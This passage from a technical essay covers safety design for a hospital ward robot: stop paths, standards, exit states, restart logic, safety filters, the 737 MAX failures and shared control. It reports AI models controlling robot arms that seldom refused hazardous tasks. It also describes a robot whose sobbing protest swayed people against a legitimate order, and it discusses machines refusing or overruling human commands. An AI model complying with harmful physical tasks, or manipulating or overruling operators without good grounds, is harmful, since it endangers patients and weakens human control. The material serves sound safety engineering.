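The planner's variable delays would also increase the separation distance. In the example above, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the nurse and the robot are both still moving. If the stop had to wait 0.8 seconds for the planner's answer, the distance would grow from 1.1 metres to 3.18. The distance has to allow for the planner's slowest answer, not just its average one, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* accordingly recommends that designers analyse the worst delays and missed deadlines along the whole route from sensor to motor.

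There is also direct evidence that current models don't reliably stop themselves. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark from the group Robocurve. Researchers gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to do five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Refusing a harmful order is different from obeying a stop command, but a hospital that relied on the model's judgement as its last safeguard would put people at serious risk.

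Engineers judge a stop path by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when someone needed it. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, defines five *performance levels*. The last column below gives the average time between dangerous failures for one machine that runs day and night and fails as often as its level allows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at the upper limit |
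|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |

The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard made level d the default for safety functions. The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes with different requirements, and includes a test of the maximum force that a robot in the less demanding class can exert. At the highest failure rate level d allows, a hospital running ten robots continuously would average one dangerous failure of the stop path about every 11 years. Someone gets hurt only if they need the stop before anyone discovers the fault, which is why safety controllers test their own circuits.

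A manufacturer would struggle to show that a planner meets level d. For switches and relays, engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from component failure data, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that self-tests catch. No such data exist for a learned model, whose mistakes depend on the scene, so the manufacturer would have to rely on testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Ten robots running continuously would need 34 years to log them, and an update to the model could put the result in doubt. The safety controller's own software can also contain mistakes, which the hourly figures don't capture. Standards address those with rules for how engineers write and check the code, which is manageable only because the code is short.

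The planner has no part in carrying out a stop, but it needs to be notified of every one. Otherwise it will keep planning as though the arm had reached the table.

### Working within the robot's reach

A technician who teaches the arm to grasp a new kind of tray has to stand much closer than 1.1 metres. Her protection is an *enabling device*, a switch that she must hold in its middle position for the arm to move. The arm stops if she lets go or squeezes hard.

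The switch needs three positions because some startled people drop what they are holding and others clench it. With a two-position switch, a technician who clenched her hand from fright or an electric shock would keep the robot moving. After a hard squeeze, she has to release the switch completely and press it again to restore motion, rather than just easing back to the middle.

Holding the enabling switch only permits motion, and a separate command has to start it. While the operator works this way, the robot has to stay at or below 250 millimetres per second. If she takes 0.7 seconds to react (an illustrative figure), the arm can travel 17.5 centimetres before her grip changes, so she still needs room to step back. In one accident that OSHA describes, a robot made a move that a worker didn't expect during programming and struck him. OSHA lists the lack of a handheld control with an enabling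 device as one possible cause.

The device protects only the person who holds it, so a second technician who steps within the robot's reach needs her own. It's also useless to a nurse who has both hands on a dressing, so it suits teaching and repair much better than ordinary work at the bedside.

### What the industrial standard leaves out

Most of these rules come from factories. ISO published the current edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpieces and the surrounding equipment. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes most of an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers. ISO avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" in this edition because, in its view, only a whole application can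 be shown to be safe to work beside. As an example, ISO says that a small payload such as a hot metal bolt is more harmful than a large box of paper tissues.

The standard applies where the public has no access and the people present are working adults. Besides healthcare robots, it excludes medical robots, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, service robots the public can approach, and robots that lift or carry people. It also excludes underwater, military, police, airborne and space robots. Part 2 leaves out driving hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so even in a warehouse it wouldn't fully cover a robot like the one on the ward.

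These exclusions follow from the assumptions behind the numbers. The 1.1-metre calculation assumes a walking adult, but a running child covers the distance faster. A patient in traction can't step away from a slow arm as a factory worker can.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is a closer fit for many robots outside factories. It covers personal and commercial uses and sets requirements for physical contact with people. In June 2026, a final draft of its second edition was awaiting approval. A ward robot that only fetches supplies might fall under it, but one that handles patients may count as a medical device, which is subject to separate rules.

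### When cutting the power is dangerous

Stopping a robot removes the danger from its movement but may leave other dangers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, and notes that an immediate halt can itself do harm when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with a person.

If the ward robot is holding a full basin above a patient's legs and its gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power drops the basin. A gripper held closed by a spring will keep its grip, and brakes on the joints will keep the arm up. Cutting electricity also leaves energy stored in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders. OSHA warns that a burst line can let a hydraulic arm drop onto a worker.

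A gripper that stays closed when the robot stops can hold a basin safely, but it can also keep a person's finger trapped. In another accident from OSHA's manual, a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post. Stopping the robot and locking its brakes would have left him pinned. ISO therefore includes a clause on moving a robot without drive power. This often means releasing the brakes by hand, one joint at a time. Someone has to support the arm first, or it may sag onto the person underneath.

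The robot could instead back away by itself. This is quicker, but it needs power and a reliable measurement of the force, and the retreating arm could hit somebody on the other side. For the ward robot, I would have the safety controller ease the arm back a few centimetres until the measured force is gone and then apply the brakes. Staff should also have a manual release that they have practised using, because a patient whose hand is caught against a bed rail can't wait for the manufacturer's technician.

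A humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut. A category 1 stop can avoid this by letting the robot crouch or sit under control before the power goes off, but that takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 3 seconds to crouch. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.96 metres in that time. Either people have to stay about five metres away, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement and for its height in case it topples, or they have to trust it to keep its balance while someone walks up to it.

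Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) quoted Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, as saying that the industry lacked even a basic button for bringing a robot to an emergency stop. She said no humanoids were "cooperatively safe", her term for robots that can share a space with people without working on the same object. She explained that most mobile robots stay safe by touching nothing, whereas humanoids are valuable because they touch things. Engineers have since made progress on the button, as shown by the wireless stop message in the humanoid cell described earlier, but that robot still works behind a light curtain.

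### A standard for robots that can fall

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which could lose their balance without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation. Once the committee reaches a consensus, ISO's wider membership comments and votes on the draft before final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. Until then, a manufacturer's claim that a humanoid meets the standard can only refer to a draft.

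According to Novanta, the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let each manufacturer choose the technical means. This is sensible for machines whose designs change every year. A rule requiring robots to cut the power would be wrong for most of them, and requiring them to crouch would be wrong for a robot with four legs. But buyers and inspectors can't check an outcome by looking for a particular relay, so they will need test results for the specific robot, load and floor.

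Even when finished, the standard won't cover a humanoid on the ward, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate second part is planned on integrating the covered robots into applications.

### An approved exit for each task

People withdraw a robot's permission to act for many reasons unrelated to danger. A patient declines a delivery, a remote operator's shift ends, or the hospital suspends a software version. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still lack authorisation. He also points out that a physical action, unlike a database entry, can't be cancelled partway through as though it had never begun. A robot that has poured half a jug of water still has to do something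 with the rest.

Each task therefore needs an approved *exit state*, the safe state in which the robot should end up when it loses permission. A designer can define one by dividing the task into phases and asking what would fall, who could be trapped and what the robot would block if it halted during each phase. The table shows this analysis for one delivery, with illustrative distances.

| What the robot is doing | If someone presses stop | If it loses permission |
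|---|---|---|
| Driving along a corridor | Brakes, then power off | Pulls over to the wall within 5 metres and parks |
| Crossing a doorway | Brakes, then power off; staff can release the wheels and push it clear | Finishes crossing, at most 2 metres, and parks |
| Holding a kit over a bed | Arm halts; brakes and gripper hold without power | Draws the arm back over its own base, still holding the kit |
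| Setting the kit on a table | Arm halts; brakes and gripper hold without power | Sets it down if less than 10 centimetres remain; otherwise lifts it back |
| Pressing against a person | Eases off until the force is gone, then power off | The same |

The columns differ because someone who presses the button may see a danger the robot can't detect, so the robot should do as little as possible. A robot that has only lost permission can take a few seconds to get out of the way.

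Those few seconds need hard limits, or the robot could use them to finish the job. Each exit should have a maximum distance, speed and duration, and the safety controller should stop the robot if it exceeds any of them. The exit should use a stored movement rather than a fresh plan from the AI planner, because distrust of the planner may be the reason for withdrawing permission. The choice between exits should depend on things that simple sensors can measure, such as the weight in the gripper, the arm's extension and the robot's position on the map, rather than on the planner's estimate of which step it has reached.

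Factories may already have some of this. Gill-Lakhowal points to the positions that valves and other parts take when they fail, and to PackML and ISA-88, which define standard operating states for packaging machines and batch processes. He advises checking whether these cover every action. He also proposes a test that withdraws authorisation at random moments and compares what the robot does with the approved exit.

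Purely random timing can miss the worst moment. If a delivery takes 300 seconds and the arm is over the bed for 6 of them, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 random withdrawals will happen while it is there. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 149 withdrawals. Testing every phase deliberately and then adding random trials takes fewer trials. Gill-Lakhowal also calls for a record of who approved the exit, how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors and what authority the robot had throughout.

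### Restarting without surprises

A stopped robot can be more dangerous than a moving one, because people walk up to it. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. Two of the accidents in OSHA's manual began with a stationary robot.

In one accident, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA's list of possible causes includes a switch that was too easy to reach or operate, and a robot that moved when its power came on, which electrical safety standards don't allow. It also includes a failure of *lockout/tagout*, the practice of isolating a machine from its energy supply, locking the isolator in the off position and attaching a tag. An emergency stop button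 can't replace that lock, because anyone passing by can release the button.

The other accident involved no switch. A worker from a service company was cleaning the reflector of a photobeam, a light beam that detects when something crosses it, while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck him. The system had treated a clear beam as evidence that nobody was there, but a beam across an entrance can't show whether someone who crossed it has left.

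OSHA accepts automatic resumption after a monitored standstill only if the system keeps checking the whole protected space for people and confirms that the space is empty. A scanner that covers all the floor around the ward robot might justify automatic resumption after someone walks past in a corridor, but not at a bedside, where blankets and curtains hide people.

Elsewhere, restarting takes two deliberate acts. A *reset* signals to the safety controller that the reason for the stop is gone, and a separate start command then sets the robot moving. The reset must not start motion, and neither must releasing the emergency stop button, because someone may twist that button free just to see whether it was stuck. The person who resets the robot should stand outside its reach, where they can see the whole space. Many designs register a reset only when the reset button is released, so a button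 taped down does nothing.

AI direction makes it easy to break this rule by accident. The navigation software in the earlier multiplexer example sent "forward" every tenth of a second. If a stop merely blocks those commands on their way to the motors, the robot will drive off within a tenth of a second of the reset, although nobody has pressed start. Arm movements from the old plan, which the robot should discard after a stop, may also be waiting in a queue. The following logic prevents both:

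```
when an authorised person presses reset:
    delete all waiting motion commands
    remain still
when an authorised person presses start:
    record the time
    ask the AI planner to look again and make a new plan
when a motion command arrives:
    reject it unless the robot has started since the last stop
    reject it if it belongs to a plan made before that start
```

The check belongs in the safety controller or the motion controller, because if it were in the planner, the robot would again depend on the planner to stay still. The same check should run after a flat battery, a software update or a power cut, when staff may not realise that the robot was mid-task.

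## When the machine may limit or refuse a human command

Under the ward robot's priority table, no nurse can remove the safety controller's speed cap. The robot therefore overrules a nurse who tells it to exceed the cap, even though she may know something it can't detect. Whether that is right depends on how firm the limit is, what it measures, and what she can do when the limit is wrong.

### Hard limits, soft limits and warnings

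No operator can exceed a *hard limit*. A *soft limit* blocks a command until the operator takes a deliberate second action, such as holding down a separate button. A *warning* describes the risk and lets the command through.

| Kind | Example on the ward robot | Suits cases where |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The arm can't press on a person above a set force | A breach can injure someone, the sensor is reliable, and staff have almost no good reason to exceed the limit |
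| Soft limit | The robot waits at an isolation room until a nurse confirms the order | Staff sometimes have a good reason that the robot can't detect |
| Warning | The tablet shows that the chosen route is crowded | The machine's information is poor, or staff can easily put a mistake right |

The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on how often people are right to try to exceed it. Suppose remote operators try 100 times a year to drive closer to a bed than the limit allows, and have good reason 95 times. A hard limit wastes four minutes on each of those 95 attempts, or 380 minutes a year. A soft limit lets them through, and the second action makes the operator reconsider in three of the other five cases. If each of the remaining two has a one-in-ten chance of injuring a patient, and the hospital would give up 4,000 minutes to prevent an injury, the expected loss is 2 × 0.1 × 4,000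 = 800 minutes, so the hard limit is better. If the chance of injury is one in fifty, the expected loss falls to 160 minutes and the soft limit is better.

The soft limit's figures hold only if the second action still makes people think. An operator who confirms 20 times a shift will soon press both buttons in one movement.

### How a safety filter works

A hard limit doesn't have to block a command outright. A *safety filter*, such as the one on the construction robot with the override grip, can change a command only as much as safety requires. It works in a loop:

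1. Take the command from the human or the AI planner.
2. Work out which commands would keep the robot in its safe set.
3. Pick the one nearest to the original, which goes through unchanged if it is already safe.
4. Execute it, measure again and repeat, many times a second.

The *safe set* contains only the conditions from which the robot can still avoid harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't brake in time to avoid the wall.

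Many filters describe the safe set with a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers uses that include car safety systems and robots walking on stepping stones. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative.

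For example, if a robot arm must stay at least 5 centimetres from a wall, *h* is its distance from the wall in centimetres minus 5. If the arm approaches at speed *v*, then *h* shrinks at speed *v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ γ × *h*. The table assumes that γ = 2 per second and that an operator keeps pushing the arm towards the wall at 40 centimetres per second. All figures are illustrative.

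| Distance to wall (cm) | h (cm) | Highest permitted approach speed (cm/s) | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 100 | Approaches at 40 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | Approaches at 40 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | Approaches at 20 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | Approaches at 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Stops approaching |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | Backs away at 4 |

If the operator is also moving the arm sideways at 30 centimetres per second, the filter doesn't change that part of the command, because moving along the wall doesn't bring the arm closer to it.

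The constant γ sets how early the filter steps in. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents an industrial filter with a single parameter for this purpose. With γ = 8, the filter would not intervene until the arm was 10 centimetres from the wall, and the arm would then have to brake at 320 centimetres per second squared. If its motors can manage only 100, it needs 8 centimetres to stop but has only 5 before the limit, so it overshoots by 3. With γ = 2, it would need to brake at only 80.

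Sometimes no command the robot can carry out would satisfy all its safety limits. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens because the motors can't do what the safety limits require. Two safety limits can also conflict, as when a robot arm has to back away from a wall but a patient is leaning in behind it. The designer has to choose in advance what the robot will do in these cases, and usually chooses braking.

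A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck. If an operator sends the robot straight at a pillar, the safe command closest to the operator's may be to stand still, even though a detour would work. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such standstills and cases where the robot circles endlessly.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because the filter there moves the arm against the operator's command based on a distance reading. If the sensor reads 3 centimetres when the wall is a metre away, the arm still backs up.

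### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Runtime assurance* means checking a controller's commands while the machine runs and changing them when necessary. A safety filter is one form. Another is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified backup. A monitor predicts where the next command would take the robot and whether the backup could still bring it to safety from there. If it couldn't, the backup takes over before the robot carries out the command.

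Suppose the ward robot drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and runs this check every tenth of a second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop and covers another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the backup has to take over when an obstacle is less than 0.35 metres ahead. The backup also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returns control as soon as the danger clears, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so many designs keep the backup in charge until the robot has stopped or a person has looked at the problem.

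This arrangement makes it easier to show that an AI planner is reliable enough for safety work. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the backup again after each update to the complex controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) went further and replaced the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

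The guarantee fails if the monitor or the backup stops running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes either one. This is a good reason to keep them on separate hardware from the planner.

The complex controller can also be a person. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors F-16 pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

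According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of an automatic system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It intervenes only after an alert pilot would have acted, when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. Waiting this long helps avoid false pull-ups, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Lift doors can intervene more readily, since reopening needlessly does very little harm.

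Auto GCAS is easy to justify because an unconscious pilot has no better information than the machine, but a limit is much harder to justify when an alert person disagrees with it.

### The argument for refusal

In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (Scientific American, 2017), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked on robot dialogue at Tufts University, argued that robots should sometimes reject an order altogether, and gave three examples. A distracted cook tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising it is still beside the hot stove. A prankster orders a care robot to fetch him a pizza while the elderly woman it accompanies is asleep on a park bench. A man reading his notes tells his car to speed up, unaware of the ice on the road. Similarly, a nurse at a desk might send a hospital robot down a corridor where a child is sitting behind a linen trolley.

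A robot needs different information to catch the problem with each order. It can catch the prankster's by checking who is allowed to redirect it, without judging whether the order is dangerous. To catch the problem with the cook's order, it has to know what happens when oil meets a hot stove.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a simple version on a small humanoid called Nao. They listed five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to, can do it now, has an obligation to the person giving the order, and would break no norm by obeying. The last two combine into a rule:

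obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

A robot must normally carry out a supervisor's order, although only an administrator may order certain goals. If the action might harm anyone, including the robot, this rule no longer applies and the robot may decline to do it.

In the demonstration, a person told the robot, standing at the edge of a table, to walk forward. Its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. It declined a second time for safety reasons. Then the person promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into his hands.

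The promise worked as the second action of a soft limit, but the robot could not check whether it was true. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into a damaging fall. That risk may be acceptable when only the robot could be harmed, but not when a patient's hand is under a robot's arm and someone at a console promises that it isn't.

Refusals also influence people for reasons unrelated to danger. In another experiment described in Scientific American, participants had to tell a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just "built". When the robot obeyed at once, every participant had it knock down that tower. When it protested, finally kneeling and making a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing, though only a stack of cans was at stake. A mistaken refusal could easily talk a nurse out of a necessary order in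 the same way. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the phrasing of a refusal matters. For the ward robot, "no support ahead" is a much better model than sobbing, because a nurse can check whether it's true.

These arguments concern orders to act. They give a robot no grounds for refusing to stop.

### When the machine is wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

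The case against letting machines overrule people is that a machine's information about the world may be wrong. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how deadly such errors can be. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some extreme manoeuvres they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct the feel. MCAS could move the aircraft against the pilots' commands based on its own measurements, so it raises the same problem as the safety filters described above, although it wasn't one of them.

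MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a replacement that had come out of an earlier repair miscalibrated.

When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees per command, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in its *Summary of the FAA’s Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Each command added to the last, regardless of the stabilizer's current position. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, puts the stabilizer's nose-down travel from level at 4.2 degrees, so two full uncorrected commands would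 be more than enough to reach that limit.

Pilots could override MCAS with switches on the control wheel that moved the stabilizer back. But releasing the switches also reset MCAS, and if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches between the pilots stopped MCAS for good by removing power from the stabilizer motor, but this left only a hand wheel for moving the stabilizer. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, a natural reaction, also interrupted nose-down movement of the stabilizer. According to KNKT, Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, since MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

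The pilots did not regain control because they had to diagnose a system that many had never heard of. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reported that Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals. An alert should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only for airlines that had bought an optional display, and Lion Air hadn't. Other alarms were also going off, and Good Morning America reported the US National Transportation Safety Board's view that these probably added to the crews' confusion.

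The pilots also had little time to respond. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds, but Courthouse News reported that Boeing's own test data showed a response taking more than ten. MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and can complete a full 2.5-degree command in ten.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before but landed safely. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) credits a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit and talked the crew through using the cutout switches. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before losing control and crashing.

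After that crash, the FAA took the earlier flight as a sign that an average crew could handle the fault without prior knowledge of it. This was weak evidence, because the earlier flight had an extra pilot watching, which an average crew doesn't have. On Flight 302, MCAS activated four times. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report of April 2019 recorded that the crew called for the cutout switches but then found that they couldn't trim the aircraft by hand. Shortly before the final dive, electric trim and MCAS were both working again.

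AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019) lists poor crew coordination, maintenance lapses and weak regulation among the Indonesian findings, so software wasn't the only cause. But a design that is safe only when the mechanics, the regulator and the crew all perform well isn't safe enough to overrule that crew.

### Conditions for a defensible limit

The failures of MCAS suggest four conditions that a machine should meet before it may limit a person's commands.

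*Independent sensing.* One faulty sensor should not be able to trigger the limit. The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is right, so the designer also has to decide what the machine should do when they disagree. Boeing could let MCAS switch off because the crew can fly without it. If the ward robot's two force sensors disagree while the arm is touching a patient, the arm should stop rather than remove the force limit. The sensors should preferably be different kinds, since identical ones can share a fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about redundant computing in general. A second laser scanner may miss the same glass door as the first, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it.

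*Bounded authority.* The machine should not be able to create a situation that the person can't recover from. As a rule of thumb:

machine's speed × person's response time ≤ the largest error the person can still correct

The limit on the machine's intervention has to cover its total effect. The original MCAS, the automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a limit on each command but none on their sum. The new version acts once per event and stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Suppose the ward robot's filter backs the arm away at 4 centimetres per second and a nurse needs three seconds to react. The arm could move 12 centimetres in that time, enough to hit a drip stand 10 centimetres behind it, so the filter needs a cap on the whole retreat, perhaps 5 centimetres.

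Operators should learn before they start work that the machine can limit their commands, and should see when it does. Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when a recovery begins and ends. A nurse whose joystick command has less effect than she expects should see the reason on her screen, such as "slowed: hand 15 cm from arm". Otherwise she may mistake the limit for a fault and push harder.

A person needs an override that works under stress, doesn't require diagnosing the problem first, and stays in effect. On the 737 MAX, the wheel switches countered MCAS quickly but only temporarily. A lasting stop required the cutout switches, which helped only if someone recognised the problem. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that pilots can now override MCAS at any time.

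A hard limit, which nobody can exceed, can still meet this last condition if it only restricts motion. A nurse who disagrees with a speed cap can stop the robot and carry the dressing kit herself. When a limit adds motion, as MCAS did and as the filter does when it backs the arm away, she must be able to cancel that motion at once. The stop button should therefore interrupt the filter's retreat as well as the planner's commands, and a nurse should be able to push the arm aside by hand if it has stopped in the wrong place.

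## Combining human and machine commands at the same moment

A safety filter changes an operator's command only when it breaches a limit, whereas blending alters even safe commands. The usual reason for blending is that people find robot arms hard to steer. An arm's gripper can move and turn in six ways, but a simple joystick controls two at a time, so the operator has to keep switching between modes.

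A blending system repeats three steps many times a second. It estimates the person's goal, computes its own command for reaching that goal, and executes a weighted sum like the construction robot's:

executed command = (1 − α) × human command + α × machine command

Here α is the machine's share, as in most of the research, whereas for that robot it was the operator's. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. The commands in the sum can be velocities, forces or positions, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025).

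Some commands can't be usefully averaged. If the person opens the gripper while the machine closes it, averaging leaves it half open, which achieves neither goal. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore blended only the arm's movement. On the real robot, when a user opened or closed the gripper, the machine could not reverse that choice for five seconds.

### Inferring the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, inferred the goal by comparing the path so far with the direct path to each candidate object. Someone who has made a large detour on the way to a cup probably isn't heading for the cup. In simplified form:

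P(goal, given the path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour / s)

P(goal) is the goal's probability before the movement began. The detour is the extra distance the current position adds to the trip, and *s* sets how much wandering the system tolerates.

Suppose a remote operator is steering the ward robot's gripper towards a table that holds a cup and a dressing kit. Past requests make the cup the more likely goal. She has moved the gripper 20 centimetres, and *s* is 5 centimetres. All figures are illustrative.

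| | Dressing kit | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she moved | 30% | 70% |
| Direct path from the start | 50 cm | 25 cm |
| Path through the current position | 20 + 31 = 51 cm | 20 + 17 = 37 cm |
| Detour | 1 cm | 12 cm |
| e^(−detour / 5) | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Probability now | 79% | 21% |

A rule that picked the nearest object would still choose the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa tested both kinds of rule on movements recorded from eight people, and the rule that used the whole path identified the right object for a larger share of each movement. They had always made the farther object the target, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but they estimated that it would have done worse anyway.

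The path rule can also mislead when one object stands behind another, because a small wobble can make the farther one seem the more likely goal. A more serious problem for a hospital is that the probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the operator is reaching for a call button that isn't on the list of goals, the system will still pick the cup or the kit and pull the arm towards it. A designer should set α to zero whenever no listed goal explains the movement well.

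### Setting the weight

Most designers raise α, the machine's share of the combined command, as the system becomes more confident about the goal. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes this relationship with three numbers: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it stops growing, and the highest α allowed. α rises linearly between the two confidence levels.

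Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and levels off at 0.8, with a maximum α of 0.6. If confidence means the probability of the likeliest goal, the operator above gets

α = 0.6 × (0.79 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.59

Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment used distance to the goal instead:

confidence = max(0, 1 − distance / D)

where D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 centimetres, the kit's distance of 31 gives a confidence of 0.38 and an α of only 0.10. At the same moment, with the same three settings, the machine's share is either 59% or 10%. A hospital that buys such a robot should ask what the manufacturer means by confidence.

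How much control the machine should take depends on how often it predicts the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students make a robot grasp objects by moving their own arms, which a camera tracked. In a "timid" mode, the machine's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached 100%. In an "aggressive" mode, the machine took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. On hard tasks, the aggressive mode saved time when the prediction was right but lost a lot of time when it was wrong. Overall, it was faster only if fewer than 16% of predictions were wrong, which means a wrong prediction lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. The 16% figure is uncertain because the sample was so small, but designers can measure the time saved by right predictions and lost to wrong ones on their own robots.

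Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

Zhou and colleagues avoided inferring a goal at all. One of their methods sets α from the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the human and machine commands point the same way, the machine's command gets nearly all the weight. The two get equal weight at a right angle, and the human's command gets nearly all of it when they point in opposite directions. Most of the shift happens close to 90 degrees, so the machine's command still has 95% of the weight at 60 degrees.

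The user can also choose the weight. Gopinath and colleagues let people ask for "more" or "a little less" help between tasks, and an experimenter adjusted the three numbers. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave people a dial that set α directly, even during a movement. A dial makes it clear who chose the weight, but a setting that suited an empty table may be wrong once somebody's hand is on the table.

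### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

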